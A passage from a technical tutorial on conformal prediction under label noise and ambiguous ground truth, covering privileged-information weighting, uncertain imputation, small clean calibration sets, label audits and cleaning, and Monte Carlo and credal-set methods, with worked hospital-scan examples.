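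The earlier result by Einbinder and colleagues on noise that flattens the class probabilities but keeps their order therefore applies. Clean coverage is at least 1−α if the sets respect the noisy ranking, which with two classes means that no set contains only the less likely label. At a given input, clean coverage is 2r|p − 1/2| higher than noisy coverage if the set contains only the more likely label, and lower by the same amount if it contains only the less likely one.

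HPS and APS sets respect the noisy ranking if the model ranks the two labels correctly and the user calibrates a single threshold. Separate thresholds for the two classes can break this property, because a strict threshold may exclude the more likely label while a loose one includes the other. The result therefore applies to marginal coverage with one threshold and does not extend to coverage within each true class.

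Flips can be symmetric at every input even if the two classes have different overall error rates. If 80% of malignant scans and 20% of benign scans are blurred, then with the flip rates above, annotators would mislabel about 32% of malignant scans and 10% of benign ones. The argument still applies despite this difference, because annotators are equally likely to mislabel either class at any given input. Overall rates can also be equal when flips at individual inputs are asymmetric.

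The assumption also limits how many labels can be wrong. If p̃ is 0.70, r(x) can be at most 0.30, because p reaches 1 at that value. In general, r(x) is at most the noisy probability of the less likely label. The average of that probability over inputs is the lowest rate at which any classifier can disagree with the recorded labels. So if some classifier agrees with 92% of the recorded labels on new data, at most 8% of the labels can be wrong.

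This limit fails when the annotator and the model make the same mistakes. In the earlier hospital example, the model agreed with 95% of the recorded labels, although 10% of them were wrong. On the inputs where both made the same mistake, the annotator nearly always wrote the wrong label, so the flip rate was far above one half. The user cannot tell from the recorded labels whether r(x) is below one half, and so has to justify this assumption from knowledge of the annotators.

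### What the guarantee costs

Plain calibration can still give very large sets. Let r be 0.2 at every input and α = 0.1. A set with one label contains the recorded label at most 80% of the time, even if the model is perfect. If a share b of the inputs receives both labels, noisy coverage is at most

b + 0.8(1−b) = 0.8 + 0.2b.

Plain calibration requires this to be at least 0.9, so b must be at least 0.5. This means that at least half of the inputs get prediction sets containing both labels, which are uninformative. For a constant flip rate r above α, the minimum share of such inputs is 1 − α/r.

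The prediction sets can be smaller if the errors are concentrated on some inputs. Suppose the annotator flips 40% of the labels on blurred scans, which make up half of the data, and none on sharp scans. The average flip rate is again 0.2, but one-label sets on the sharp scans miss nothing. One-label sets on half of the blurred scans use up all the permitted misses (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1), so only a quarter of all scans need both labels. This requires a score that adds the second label on blurred scans before sharp ones. A model trained on plenty of similarly noisy labels tends to produce such a score, because it learns probabilities close to 0.6 on blurred scans and close to 1 on sharp ones.

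A user can't safely shrink these sets by lowering the threshold, because the same recorded labels could also arise if every label were correct and the scans were truly ambiguous. In that case, plain calibration would already have the right coverage.

### When the noise or the model gets the order wrong

If annotators overlook malignant scans more often than they wrongly report them, the noise can reverse the ranking of the labels. For example, if 60% of the scans at an input are malignant, and annotators record 40% of those as benign but label all benign scans correctly, the noisy probability of malignant is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so benign becomes the more likely label. The set {benign} contains 64% of the recorded labels but only 40% of the clean ones. Both flip rates are below one half, but this doesn't guarantee that the ranking is preserved when the flips are asymmetric. With these error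 rates, the noise reverses the ranking at every input where the clean probability of malignant is between 0.5 and 0.83.

The same thing can happen with three classes. Let the clean probabilities at some input be (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and let annotators record 40% of class 1 as class 2. This moves 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the probability from class 1 to class 2, so the noisy probabilities are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The set {2} contains the noisy label 60% of the time and the clean label 40% of the time. The set {1, 2} contains either label 90% of the time, because the errors only move probability between its two classes. This kind of noise therefore doesn't change the coverage of sets that keep commonly confused classes together.

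With three classes, even symmetric confusion can push clean coverage below noisy coverage. Suppose the true probabilities are again (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and annotators swap classes 1 and 2 with probability 0.2 and classes 1 and 3 with probability 0.3, in both directions. The noisy probabilities are then (0.36, 0.42, 0.22), so class 2 becomes the most likely. The set {2} has noisy coverage of 42% and clean coverage of 40%. The loss is small, but it shows that symmetric errors between every pair of labels are not enough to extend the two-class result to more classes.

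A poor model can reduce coverage even with harmless noise. In the next example, each scan's true class is certain, and annotators flip 40% of the labels on blurred scans and none on sharp scans. Each prediction set contains only the class the model ranks first, which is always right on sharp scans and always wrong on blurred ones.

| Scans | Share | Noisy coverage | Clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
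| Sharp | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Blurred | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 88% | 80% |

The annotators mislabel 8% of all scans, and coverage falls by eight points, the most that the disagreement-rate bound allows.

Such ranking mistakes are most likely where the noise is strongest. At p = 0.9 and r = 0.4, the noisy probability is only 0.08 above one half, compared with 0.40 for clean labels. The number of labels needed to learn which class is more likely is roughly proportional to one over the square of this distance, so learning it from noisy labels takes about 25 times as many. A user can check the model's ranking by grouping similar inputs and comparing the model's first choice with the most common recorded label. This tests only the noisy ranking, so it can't show whether the noise has reversed the clean ranking.

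### Information that exists only for the calibration data

Further progress requires information beyond inputs and recorded labels. Databases often store who labelled a scan, how experienced that person was, or how long the labelling took. Machine learning researchers call this privileged information because it is not available for a new scan, which nobody has labelled yet. In *Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information*, Feldman and Romano (2024) use it to calibrate a threshold for prediction sets that cover the clean label.

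Their method, privileged conformal prediction, requires the user to know which calibration labels are wrong. That is a strong requirement. With two classes, a user who knew this could flip the wrong labels. With more classes, a user can know that a label is wrong without knowing the right one, for instance when a second reader rejects a diagnosis but doesn't supply another. The method also applies to missing labels, where the database shows which ones are missing.

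Discarding the wrong labels and calibrating on the rest tends to set the threshold too low, because the remaining scans are usually easier than average and so have lower scores. Suppose that experts label half of 1,000 scans and get 95% right, and that trainees label the other half, which happen to be harder, and get 60% right. This leaves 475 correct labels from experts and 300 from trainees. A threshold that covers 96% of the experts' scans and 80.5% of the trainees' scans covers 90% of the correctly labelled ones, but only about 88% of new scans, which come equally from both groups.

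Feldman and Romano restore the balance with weights. Let A be the privileged information, here the type of annotator. A correctly labelled scan with A = a gets the weight

w(a) = P(label correct) / P(label correct | A = a).

In the example, 77.5% of all labels are correct, so the weights are 0.775/0.95 = 0.82 for experts and 0.775/0.60 = 1.29 for trainees. The 475 expert scans and the 300 trainee scans now have the same total weight, 387.5.

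This works if, given A, whether a label is correct is independent of the scan and its true class. The 300 scans that trainees labelled correctly are then a random sample of all the scans they labelled. Every value of A must also have some correct labels, because weighting cannot make up for a group that has none.

Weighted conformal prediction, an older method, would use these weights directly. It takes a weighted quantile of the scores and places the new case's own weight at infinity, as the n+1 in ordinary calibration accounts for the new score. But the weight of a new scan depends on A, which is unknown. Feldman and Romano handle this in three steps.

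1. Choose a small number β between 0 and α, such as 0.01.
2. Treat each calibration case in turn as if it were the new case, including those with wrong labels. Compute its threshold by weighted conformal prediction at level 1−α+β, using only the scores of correctly labelled cases.
3. Take the 1−β quantile of these thresholds, counting one extra threshold at infinity, and use it for all new cases.

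Step 3 can be simplified to a single weighted quantile in which the new case is given the 1−β quantile of all the weights. This gives the same result because a larger weight for the new case puts more weight at infinity and can only raise the threshold. In the example, the new case gets the trainees' weight, 1.29, so the total weight is 775 + 1.29 = 776.3. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 706.4, which is 91% of the total.

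The proof adds the probabilities of two failures. The first is that the new case's true weight exceeds the weight used in the calculation. This has probability at most β, because the weights of the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. The second is that a set built with the true weight would miss the clean label, which has probability at most α−β. The total is at most α, so clean coverage is at least 1−α. The theorem requires the exact weights. It holds for every β between 0 and α, and the choice of β affects only the size of the sets.

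### How much the privileged information must explain

If trainees make more mistakes on blurred scans than on sharp ones, their correctly labelled scans include too few blurred ones, and a weight based only on the type of annotator does not correct this bias. An appendix by Feldman and Romano corrects it by letting the probability of a correct label depend on both the input X and A. The weight becomes P(label correct) / P(label correct | X, A), and the errors may then depend on anything visible in the scan.

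However, given the input and A, an annotator must still be equally likely to make a mistake whatever the true class. This is the multi-class form of the symmetric flips above. Suppose half of the scans at some input are malignant, and annotators recognise 60% of the malignant scans and all of the benign ones. Then 62.5% of the correctly labelled scans at that input are benign. These correctly labelled scans all get the same weight, so this kind of weighting cannot restore the true share of 50%. Overlooked cases of a serious disease therefore remain a problem unless A explains why the annotators missed them.

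Feldman and Romano tested the method on CIFAR-10N, which contains CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by human annotators, who make errors. They calibrated on one annotator's label per image and treated the original CIFAR-10 label as clean. The privileged information was the number of different labels that three annotators gave the image and the time taken to label a batch of ten images. They used the HPS score with a 90% target and estimated the weights from the data. Over 20 random splits, plain calibration covered too much when it used all labels and too little when it used only the correct ones. The privileged method came much closer to 90% but stayed slightly above it. Its sets were about as large as those of weighted conformal prediction with access to A for the test images, which is not available in practice.

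This is encouraging because the estimated weights were imperfect and the privileged information probably didn't explain all errors. But the researchers knew which labels were wrong only because they had clean labels for the whole data set. A user with those clean labels could calibrate on them and would not need the method.

The paper also compares this method with a more direct approach, which predicts a range of plausible values of A for each new case and uses the largest weight in that range. The direct approach has the same guarantee but gave larger sets. In experiments with missing numerical labels, its coverage was around 95% instead of 90%, because the range could include rare values of A with extreme weights.

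### When the weights are wrong

In practice, users have to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to predict from A whether a label is correct. (Feldman and Romano's printed estimate of P(label correct) is the share of wrong labels, but this constant cancels when the weights are normalised.) *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) examines how errors in the weights affect coverage.

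They start with an error δ that is the same for every case. Adding a positive δ to every weight makes the weights more equal, so the threshold moves towards the one from unweighted calibration on the correct labels. With δ = 1, the trainees' weight in the example would be 2.29 and the experts' 1.82. The ratio falls from 1.58 to 1.26, so the correction loses about half of its effect. A moderate negative δ exaggerates the difference between the weights.

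If the unweighted threshold is higher than the correctly weighted one, coverage is safe for any positive δ. If it is lower, as in the example, δ must lie roughly between −1 and 0, on a scale where the average weight is 1. When one of these conditions holds with probability at least 1−ε, the theorem guarantees clean coverage of at least 1−α−ε, where ε is a failure probability, not the noise rate. Simulations with two artificial data sets, one for each situation, matched the predicted ranges of δ.

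Errors in the weights therefore do the most harm when calibration on the correct labels alone gives too little coverage, which is when weighting is needed. The weights must then either be accurate or exaggerate the differences between annotators. An estimator that misses some of these differences makes the weights too equal and leaves coverage too low. Cautious statistical estimates often do this because they pull the groups towards the overall average.

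If the errors vary from case to case, the conditions become more complicated and also depend on how the errors are distributed. The safe region is still generally large when unweighted calibration over-covers and narrow when it under-covers. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that checking these conditions requires the true weights. The theorem therefore helps explain why estimated weights often work, but we can't use it to certify a particular set of weights.

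### Replacing wrong labels with uncertain ones

Privileged information sometimes predicts the label better than it predicts the errors. A pathologist's biopsy report, for example, contains a lot of information about the tumour but little about which radiologist misread the scan. For such cases, Feldman and colleagues propose uncertain imputation, which replaces each wrong label with an estimate plus realistic random error. The method needs no weights, but the user must again know which labels are wrong.

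1. Train the usual model on the inputs alone, and a second model that predicts the label from both the input and A.
2. Set aside some correctly labelled cases as a reference set, and compute the second model's error on each of them.
3. For each calibration case with a wrong label, take the second model's prediction and add the error of a randomly chosen reference case with the same or similar A.
4. Calibrate as usual on the correct labels and the new ones together.

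If the second model estimates a tumour's diameter as 20 mm, and the tumour in the randomly chosen reference case was 3 mm larger than estimated, the new label is 23 mm. Without the random error, the replacement labels would be too predictable, so their scores and the threshold would be too low. In the experiments, coverage was consistently too low when the replacement labels used the second model's estimates alone.

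The theorem for uncertain imputation concerns prediction intervals for numerical labels. It assumes that, given A, whether a label is correct is independent of the input and the clean label, as in the original weighting method. The clean label must also be the sum of two parts, a function of the input and A, and random variation whose distribution depends only on A. The second model's error may be large, but given A, it must be independent of both that function's value and the prediction interval. Finally, the clean label's distribution must be concentrated inside the interval, meaning that at any distance from either end, the density outside is no higher than the density at the same distance inside.

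Under these assumptions, the procedure turns the unknown noise into noise that preserves the coverage guarantee. A replaced label contains the second model's error for the current case and, with the opposite sign, its error for the reference case. Given A, both errors have the same distribution, so their difference is symmetric around zero, and the replaced label behaves like a clean label with symmetric noise added. Because the density is lower outside the interval than inside, this noise moves more labels out of the interval than into it. The interval covers the replaced labels with probability at least 1−α, so it covers the clean labels at least as often. The theorem assumes that the borrowed errors come from their true distribution, which a finite reference set only approximates.

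Feldman and colleagues ran tests on five real data sets, including Facebook comment counts, house prices and medical use. They removed 20% of the labels in a non-random way and used one or more informative features as privileged information. Uncertain imputation and the weighting method with estimated weights both reached the 90% target, while calibration on only the remaining labels fell short. In an artificial example where the weights were hard to estimate, uncertain imputation still reached the target but the weighting method fell short. The weighting method with estimated weights also missed the target in another of their experiments on the medical data.

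Moderate violations of the assumptions did little harm to coverage. On the house data, coverage was still 91.2% when the second model's errors had a partial correlation of almost 0.2 with the ends of the intervals, although the theorem requires independence. Adding noise to the privileged information raised coverage, because less accurate predictions led to larger random errors and wider intervals. However, borrowing errors from cases regardless of their value of A reduced coverage below the target.

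These tests used missing labels, but they are still relevant to known errors because both methods treat a label known to be wrong as missing. A bigger gap is that the imputation theorem doesn't apply to classes, since a numerical error such as 3 mm can't be added to a label such as "benign". None of the experiments replaces wrong class labels either. A natural substitute would draw the new label from estimated class probabilities given the input and A. If these probabilities were exactly right and the independence assumption held, the completed data would have the same distribution as clean data. The proof for intervals gives no guarantee when the probabilities are wrong.

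Users who are unsure which method fits their data can combine them. Feldman and colleagues take the union of the sets from unweighted calibration on correct labels, the weighting method and uncertain imputation. If any one of these sets reaches the target coverage, the union does too, because it contains every label in that set. When all three methods use the same model and score, taking the union means using the highest of the three thresholds. In an artificial test, the union fell below the target coverage when all three components were deliberately bad, but one good component was enough to restore it.

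Both newer methods assume that the privileged information explains which labels are wrong, and the union doesn't remove that assumption. If annotators miss faint malignancies for reasons not in the records, both methods can fail at once, and unweighted calibration is likely to fail too.

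## Using a few correct labels, or several labels per item

A small number of correct labels can replace assumptions about how the errors arise. Suppose a hospital has thousands of scans with noisy labels and can pay a specialist to label a few hundred correctly. It can calibrate on the specialist's labels, or use them to measure or correct the errors in the noisy labels.

### Calibrating on the correct labels alone

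The simplest option is to ignore the noisy labels and run ordinary split conformal prediction on the correct ones. The guarantee then holds for the clean label regardless of the noise, as long as the specialist's scans are a random sample of the kind of scans on which the hospital will use the prediction sets.

With 99 correct labels and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and the realised coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is 3 percentage points. About 6% of possible calibration sets give a coverage below 85%. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score*, approximate the variance as α(1−α)/(n+2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many labels. They also work out the case of ten labels, where the threshold is the largest score and coverage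 falls below 80% with probability 10.7%. (They write that coverage overshoots the target by about 6.6 points in this case. That figure is the average distance from the target in either direction, and mean coverage is 90.9%.)

It takes several noisy labels to match one correct label, even when the noise model is exactly right. In the earlier example with ten classes, uniform noise of ε = 0.2 and 1.5 labels per set, the corrected threshold is the 75th percentile of the noisy scores. With n noisy labels, the standard error of the estimated clean coverage is roughly √(0.75 × 0.25/n)/0.8, so about 325 noisy labels give the same precision as 99 correct ones. The ratio is higher if the user wants proof that coverage reaches 90% for at least 999 in 1,000 calibration sets. With 99 correct labels, using the 98th smallest score as the threshold achieves this, at an average coverage of 98%. The margin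 of Penso and colleagues shrinks to the same eight percentage points only with about 1,460 noisy labels.

When the noise depends on the input in unknown ways, no number of noisy labels is enough to guarantee accurate coverage. If 5% of the labels are wrong, plain calibration can miss the target coverage by five points in either direction, however large the calibration set. With 400 correct labels, the standard deviation of coverage is only 1.5 points. Calibrating directly on correct labels therefore beats every correction when the user needs only marginal coverage, does not understand the noise well, and can get a few hundred correct labels.

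A small set of correct labels does much worse at coverage within each class. If ten equally common classes share about 100 labels, each class threshold is the largest of roughly ten scores. Each class then has a 10.7% chance of coverage below 80%, and there is a 68% chance that at least one of the ten falls below that level. With 100 classes, most thresholds are infinite. Zhou and colleagues note that 100 labels for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would total 100,000.

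Marginal coverage has the same Beta distribution regardless of the number of classes, but an unlucky threshold enlarges prediction sets more when there are many classes. A threshold that is slightly too high may admit one extra label out of ten, or dozens out of 1,000. In ImageNet runs with the APS score, Zhou and colleagues found that small calibration sets sometimes produced very large prediction sets.

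### Adding cases without labels

Zhou and colleagues try to stabilise the threshold with unlabelled cases. A hospital could use their method, SemiCP, by keeping the specialist's labels and treating all other scans as unlabelled.

For each unlabelled case, the method computes the score of the model's first choice. This score is usually too low, because the first choice is the label the model ranks as most plausible. To correct it, the method finds the labelled case with the closest first-choice score and adds the difference between that case's correct-label score and its first-choice score. It then calibrates on the n real and N estimated scores together.

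SemiCP reduced the average gap between actual and target coverage by 77% and the prediction set size by 5.7% on CIFAR-10, with 20 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled images. In theory, 20 labels alone give an average gap of 5.0 percentage points, so a 77% reduction would leave just over one point.

The coverage theorem offers less reassurance. It bounds clean coverage from below by 1−α plus

N/(N+n) × (F(q) − F̃(q)),

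where F(q) is the share of true scores at or below the threshold q, and F̃(q) is the same share for the estimated scores. But F(q) is the clean coverage itself, so the bound restates the problem unless the user knows how good the estimated scores are. More unlabelled data do not improve them, since every adjustment comes from the n labelled cases. If the model is right on 95% of images, there is a 36% chance that it makes no mistake on the 20 labelled ones. All adjustments are then zero, and the threshold tends to be too low. Averaged over many runs, the method may still be far more stable than calibration on 20 labels, as the experiments suggest.

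### Estimating the noise matrix

Correct labels also make it possible to estimate the error rates that the threshold corrections need. Sesia and colleagues estimate M, their matrix of the probabilities of each true class given the recorded label, by comparing how a classifier behaves on clean and noisy labels.

Let Qₗⱼ be the probability that the classifier predicts class j for a case that truly belongs to class l, and let Q̃ₖⱼ be the same probability for a case recorded as k. If the errors depend only on the true class, the classifier's predictions for the cases recorded as k are a mixture of its predictions for the true classes, with weights Mₖₗ, so

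Q̃ = MQ, and therefore V = M⁻¹ = QQ̃⁻¹.

Suppose a classifier predicts "malignant" for 10% of truly benign scans, 80% of truly malignant scans, and 17% of scans recorded as benign. If a share w of the scans recorded as benign are truly malignant, then 0.10(1−w) + 0.80w = 0.17, which gives w = 0.10.

The procedure splits a noisy sample in two, trains the classifier on one half and computes Q̃ on the other. It computes Q on a separate clean sample, which can consist of entirely different scans. Noisy labels are usually plentiful, so most of the error in the estimate of w comes from Q. This error can be large. If the clean sample includes 50 benign scans and the classifier happens to classify seven as malignant instead of five, the estimate falls from 10% to 4.5%.

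If the specialist relabels scans that already have a recorded label, the hospital can estimate M more simply, by counting how many of the scans recorded as benign are malignant according to the specialist. This count requires no classifier and no assumption about the errors, but the threshold correction that uses M still assumes that the errors depend only on the true class.

Ten classes lead to 100 probabilities, too many for a small clean sample. Sesia and colleagues therefore recommend imposing a structure on M when there is a good reason for it. Uniform noise has a single unknown, ε. If the classifier agrees with a share a of the clean labels and a share ã of the noisy ones, then ã = (1−ε)a + ε/K, so

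ε = (a − ã)/(a − 1/K).

For ten classes, agreement rates of 92% and 87.8% give ε = 0.051. But with only 100 clean labels, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.03.

In simulations with two classes and ε = 0.2, Sesia and colleagues compared three versions of their optimistic method, which used the true ε, a point estimate of it, or a 99% bootstrap confidence interval for it. The point-estimate version performed almost as well as the true-ε version, and it also did well with four and eight classes under more complex noise. The interval version gave clearly smaller sets than plain calibration only when the clean sample was large, even with the interval's upper limit set to the true ε. The theorem applies only to the interval version, so users who choose the point estimate to get smaller sets give up the proven guarantee.

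On CIFAR-10H, ε was estimated from a set of clean images one-tenth the size of the calibration set. The plug-in version kept valid marginal coverage, and its prediction sets shrank as the calibration set grew. None of these comparisons includes calibration on the clean images alone. With 9,500 noisy images there were 950 clean ones, enough to calibrate directly without a noise model and with a standard deviation of one percentage point in coverage. The case for estimating M is stronger for coverage within each class, because 950 images leave only about 95 per class, while a simple noise model may have just one or two unknowns.

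### Auditing the recorded labels

In an audit, the specialist relabels a random sample of the scans and the hospital counts the disagreements. If the specialist disagrees with 9 of 300 recorded labels, the estimated disagreement rate r is 3%, with an exact 95% upper limit of 5.2%. The correction for the worst possible noise calibrates at α − r, and using the upper limit for r gives 0.1 − 0.052 = 0.048. With 999 other scans as the calibration set, the threshold becomes the 952nd smallest score instead of the 900th.

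The upper limit protects against an audit that happens to find too few errors. The plain estimate of 3% would be enough on average over all possible audits, because estimates that are too low in some audits are balanced by estimates that are too high in others. A hospital that runs only one audit will usually prefer the limit.

The limit depends heavily on the quality of the audit. If the specialist is also wrong on up to 2% of scans, r could be as high as 7.2%. A scan that the specialist and the original annotator both get wrong in the same way doesn't appear as a disagreement, and such shared mistakes are more likely if the specialist can see the recorded label. Missing scans can raise the limit even more. If 5% of scans had no chance of entering the audit, for instance because their files are in another archive, all of them might have wrong labels, so the limit becomes 0.95 × 5.2% + 5%,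 or 9.9%.

| Audit with 9 disagreements in 300 | Upper limit for r | Calibration level | Threshold among 999 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, specialist always right | 5.2% | 0.048 | 952nd smallest |
| Specialist wrong on up to 2% of scans | 7.2% | 0.028 | 972nd smallest |
| 5% of scans could not enter the audit | 9.9% | 0.001 | Infinite |

The hospital can make better use of the specialist's labels by testing clean coverage directly, rather than only counting disagreements. It calibrates on other scans as usual, builds prediction sets for the 300 audited scans, and counts how many contain the specialist's label. If 276 do, clean coverage is about 92%, with a 95% lower confidence limit of 88.9%. The disagreement rate alone guarantees only 90% − 5.2% = 84.8%, so the direct test may show that the sets need little or no correction.

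The recorded labels can make this test more precise. Clean and noisy coverage can differ only on the nine scans where the labels differ. Suppose the prediction sets contain only the specialist's label for seven of them, only the recorded label for one, and both labels for the last. Clean coverage then exceeds noisy coverage by an estimated 6/300, or two points, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If the hospital finds 90% noisy coverage on several thousand other scans, its estimate of clean coverage is again 92%, but the standard error is about 0.9 points instead of 1.6. With so few disagreements, though, this standard error is only a rough guide. The hospital could repeat the calculation for several thresholds and choose the one with an estimated clean coverage of 90%. This approach follows the logic of prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few correct labels with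 many noisy ones, which Zhou and colleagues mention as related to their own method.

Testing each class separately takes far more labels. If 30 of the 300 audited scans are malignant and the sets cover all 30, the lower limit for that class is 90.5%, just enough to confirm the target. If the sets cover 27, the lower limit is 76%. To audit more malignant scans, the hospital has to sample from all recorded classes. Sampling only scans recorded as malignant would leave out the malignant scans recorded as benign, which the sets may be most likely to miss. If the hospital samples some recorded classes more heavily than others, it must weight the results to correct for that.

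### Cleaning the calibration labels

A user can also try to remove the label errors instead of measuring them. The method in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* needs no correct labels. It draws many random subsets of the data, trains a classifier on each and measures its cross-validated error. Each item's score is the average error of the subsets that contain it. A wrong label slightly raises the error of any subset it is in, so mislabelled items should have higher scores. With 1,000 items, each included in a subset with probability 0.4, the share of wrong labels is on average only 0.0015 higher in subsets containing a given wrong label than in subsets containing a given correct one. The paper uses two million subsets to illustrate the effect.

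The algorithm finds a cut-off between the two groups of averages, deletes the half of the suspected items with the highest values, and repeats until the cross-validated error stops falling. In the CIFAR-10H experiment mentioned earlier, cleaning cut the share of wrong labels from 4.6% to below 0.9%. With 500 and 3,500 images, the resulting prediction sets were smaller than those from the correction by Sesia and colleagues, but with 6,500 and 9,500 they were slightly larger. Coverage was also higher, which the paper counts as an advantage, but coverage above the 90% target is not a gain in itself.

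For the largest calibration sets, the algorithm kept 8,853 of 9,500 images. About 437 labels were wrong at the start and 73 at the end, so it deleted some 364 wrong labels and 284 correct ones. (The figures for the smallest sets don't quite add up. A fall from 4.6% to 0.85% of 500 images means deleting about 19 wrong labels, but the algorithm deleted fewer than 16 images on average.)

Selective cleaning does not keep the conformal guarantee. The rank argument requires the calibration cases to be exchangeable with the new case, but the algorithm deletes cases that are hard for a classifier, and the new case is not filtered this way. If the 284 correctly labelled images all had scores above the threshold and the 73 remaining wrong labels all scored below it, clean coverage would be about 87%. The measured coverage stayed above 90%, so the actual effect was milder. The paper proves theorems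 about the separation of clean and noisy items, but none about coverage.

Cleaning also fails when the model and the annotator make the same mistakes. In the earlier hospital example, both gave the same wrong label to 10% of scans, and the annotator was right on another 5% where the model was wrong. A filter that deletes labels the model disagrees with would remove the correct labels on that 5% and keep all the wrong ones.

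If a specialist is available, relabelling the suspicious images is safer than deleting them. In the example, this would take 647 labels. All 9,500 images would stay in the calibration set, about 0.8% of the labels would still be wrong, and the disagreement-rate bound would give clean coverage of at least 89%. Having the specialist label 647 randomly chosen images instead would allow direct calibration, with an average coverage of 90% and a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Relabelling the suspicious images makes more sense for coverage within each class, where every correct label matters.

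### When the experts themselves disagree

All of these methods assume that a specialist can supply the right label, but when experts disagree, more opinions may not show which label is right. The usual practice is to calibrate on the majority vote. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, argue that this hides uncertainty that the prediction sets should express.

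Suppose that six of ten radiologists call a scan benign and four call it malignant. The set {benign} always contains the majority vote, but it contains the opinion of a randomly chosen radiologist only 60% of the time. Stutz and colleagues call the first rate voted coverage and the second aggregated coverage. In their study of skin conditions, sets calibrated on voted labels for 72% coverage had aggregated coverage about ten percentage points below that target, on average. The opposite happened in the earlier CIFAR-10H experiment, where sets calibrated on single opinions contained the majority vote more often than intended.

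Their method, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, calibrates on all the opinions.

1. For each of the n calibration items, turn the annotations into a probability for each label. With one label per annotator, this is the share of annotators who chose it. For ranked diagnoses, a condition in second place counts half as much as one in first place, a condition in third place a third as much, and so on.
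2. Draw m labels at random from these probabilities and compute the score of each.
3. Sort all mn scores and take the ⌈(1−α)m(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold.

With 999 items, ten draws per item and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 9,000th smallest of 9,990 scores.

With m = 1, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction on one randomly drawn opinion per item, so aggregated coverage is at least 1−α. However, the threshold depends on which opinions are drawn. Drawing more opinions per item makes it more stable, but several scores from the same item are not exchangeable with the single score of a new item, so the rank argument no longer applies and the proven guarantee drops to 1−2α. For the skin conditions, with α = 0.28, that is only 44%. In the experiments, coverage still stayed close to 1−α, and the method closed the ten-point gap.

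The factor of two comes from averaging p-values. In each of the m rounds of draws, the relative rank of the new case's score is a valid p-value, so it is at most α with probability at most α. An average of dependent p-values can be that low with probability up to 2α. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids this by using e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 for the right label. Their average is also an e-value, and excluding every label with an e-value of at least 1/α gives coverage of at least 1−α. This coverage guarantee relies on Markov's inequality, which is often loose, so the sets may be larger than necessary.

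Stutz and colleagues offer another repair, which splits the calibration data and uses the second part to learn how the averaged p-values are distributed. It guarantees coverage of (1−α)(1−δ), where δ is a small failure probability, but it needs a margin for sampling error. With 500 items in the second part and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.073, so the procedure must be run with a target miss rate of 2.7% when the user asked for 10%. The method also seems to gain little, because the averaged p-value depends on a label only through its score. The second part, with one drawn label per item, therefore effectively sets the threshold, and ordinary calibration on that part would guarantee 1−α with no margin.

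For a fixed budget, collecting one opinion on each of many items gives the most precise threshold for aggregated coverage, because a second opinion on the same scan partly repeats the first, while an opinion on a new scan adds independent information. Several opinions per item are useful when scans are scarce, and necessary when the target is the panel's majority view.

Monte Carlo conformal prediction covers the labels that experts would give. If most dermatologists mistake one condition for another, the prediction sets will reliably contain the wrong condition. Stutz and colleagues accept this limit because nobody observes labels from the true distribution. They point out that calibration on majority votes has the same limit, though it is left unstated.

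### Predicting the spread of opinions

Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, predict how opinion is divided among the labels, which a set of labels alone doesn't show. Their method outputs a credal set, a set of probability distributions that should contain the true distribution over the labels.

The calibration data consist of inputs paired with distributions over the labels. The score is the distance, such as total variation, between an item's distribution and the model's prediction. The user calibrates a threshold q on these scores as usual, and the credal set for a new input contains every distribution within distance q of the model's prediction. If the model predicts 0.60 normal, 0.30 benign and 0.10 malignant for a scan, and q is 0.15, the set allows any probability of "benign" between 0.15 and 0.45. A small credal set near equal probabilities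 for all classes means that the scan is clearly ambiguous, whereas a large set means that the label probabilities themselves are uncertain.

If the calibration distributions are correct, the set contains the new item's distribution with probability at least 1−α, by the usual rank argument. In practice, each calibration distribution is estimated from the share of a limited number of annotators who chose each label. This estimation error matters more here than in Monte Carlo conformal prediction, where it is right to sample a random opinion even if only three people labelled each scan.

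Javanmardi and colleagues correct for the sampling error under the additional assumption that, for every input, the scores of the true and observed distributions differ by less than a tolerance τ with probability at least 1−δ. The user calibrates at the level (α−δ)/(1−δ) and adds τ to the threshold. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the level is 0.053. This is stricter than necessary, and a level of α(1−δ) = 0.095 is enough. The true distribution is fixed once the input is known, so whenever it lies outside the enlarged set, the observed distribution lies outside the original set with probability at least 1−δ.

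The tolerance is harder to set. If opinion on an input is evenly split between two labels, the share observed among 100 annotators is within 0.10 of one half about 96% of the time. With five annotators, there is a 6% chance that all of them agree, so for δ = 0.05 the tolerance has to exceed 0.5. A prediction of an even split would then allow every possible distribution. Javanmardi and colleagues regard the choice of τ and δ as an open problem.

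They tested the method without this correction on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They treated the shares of the 100 annotators choosing each label as the true distribution. In each of ten runs, they used 500 of the 3,113 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing, and average coverage was at or above the target. In simulations with known distributions, they calibrated on shares from 1, 5, 10 or 100 sampled labels per item. Coverage of the true distribution reached 90% in almost every case, even with one label per item, because the noisy shares were further from the model's predictions and raised the threshold. Using more labels per item lowered the threshold and made the prediction sets smaller.

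*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2025) develops a related construction and uses it to separate ambiguity in the labels from the model's lack of knowledge. The credal set has no formula for the scores that Javanmardi and colleagues tested, so they approximate it by checking a grid of distributions. The grid needed 19,969 points for three classes, and the method quickly becomes impractical as the number of classes grows.

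## Numerical labels, other error rates and data that arrive in sequence

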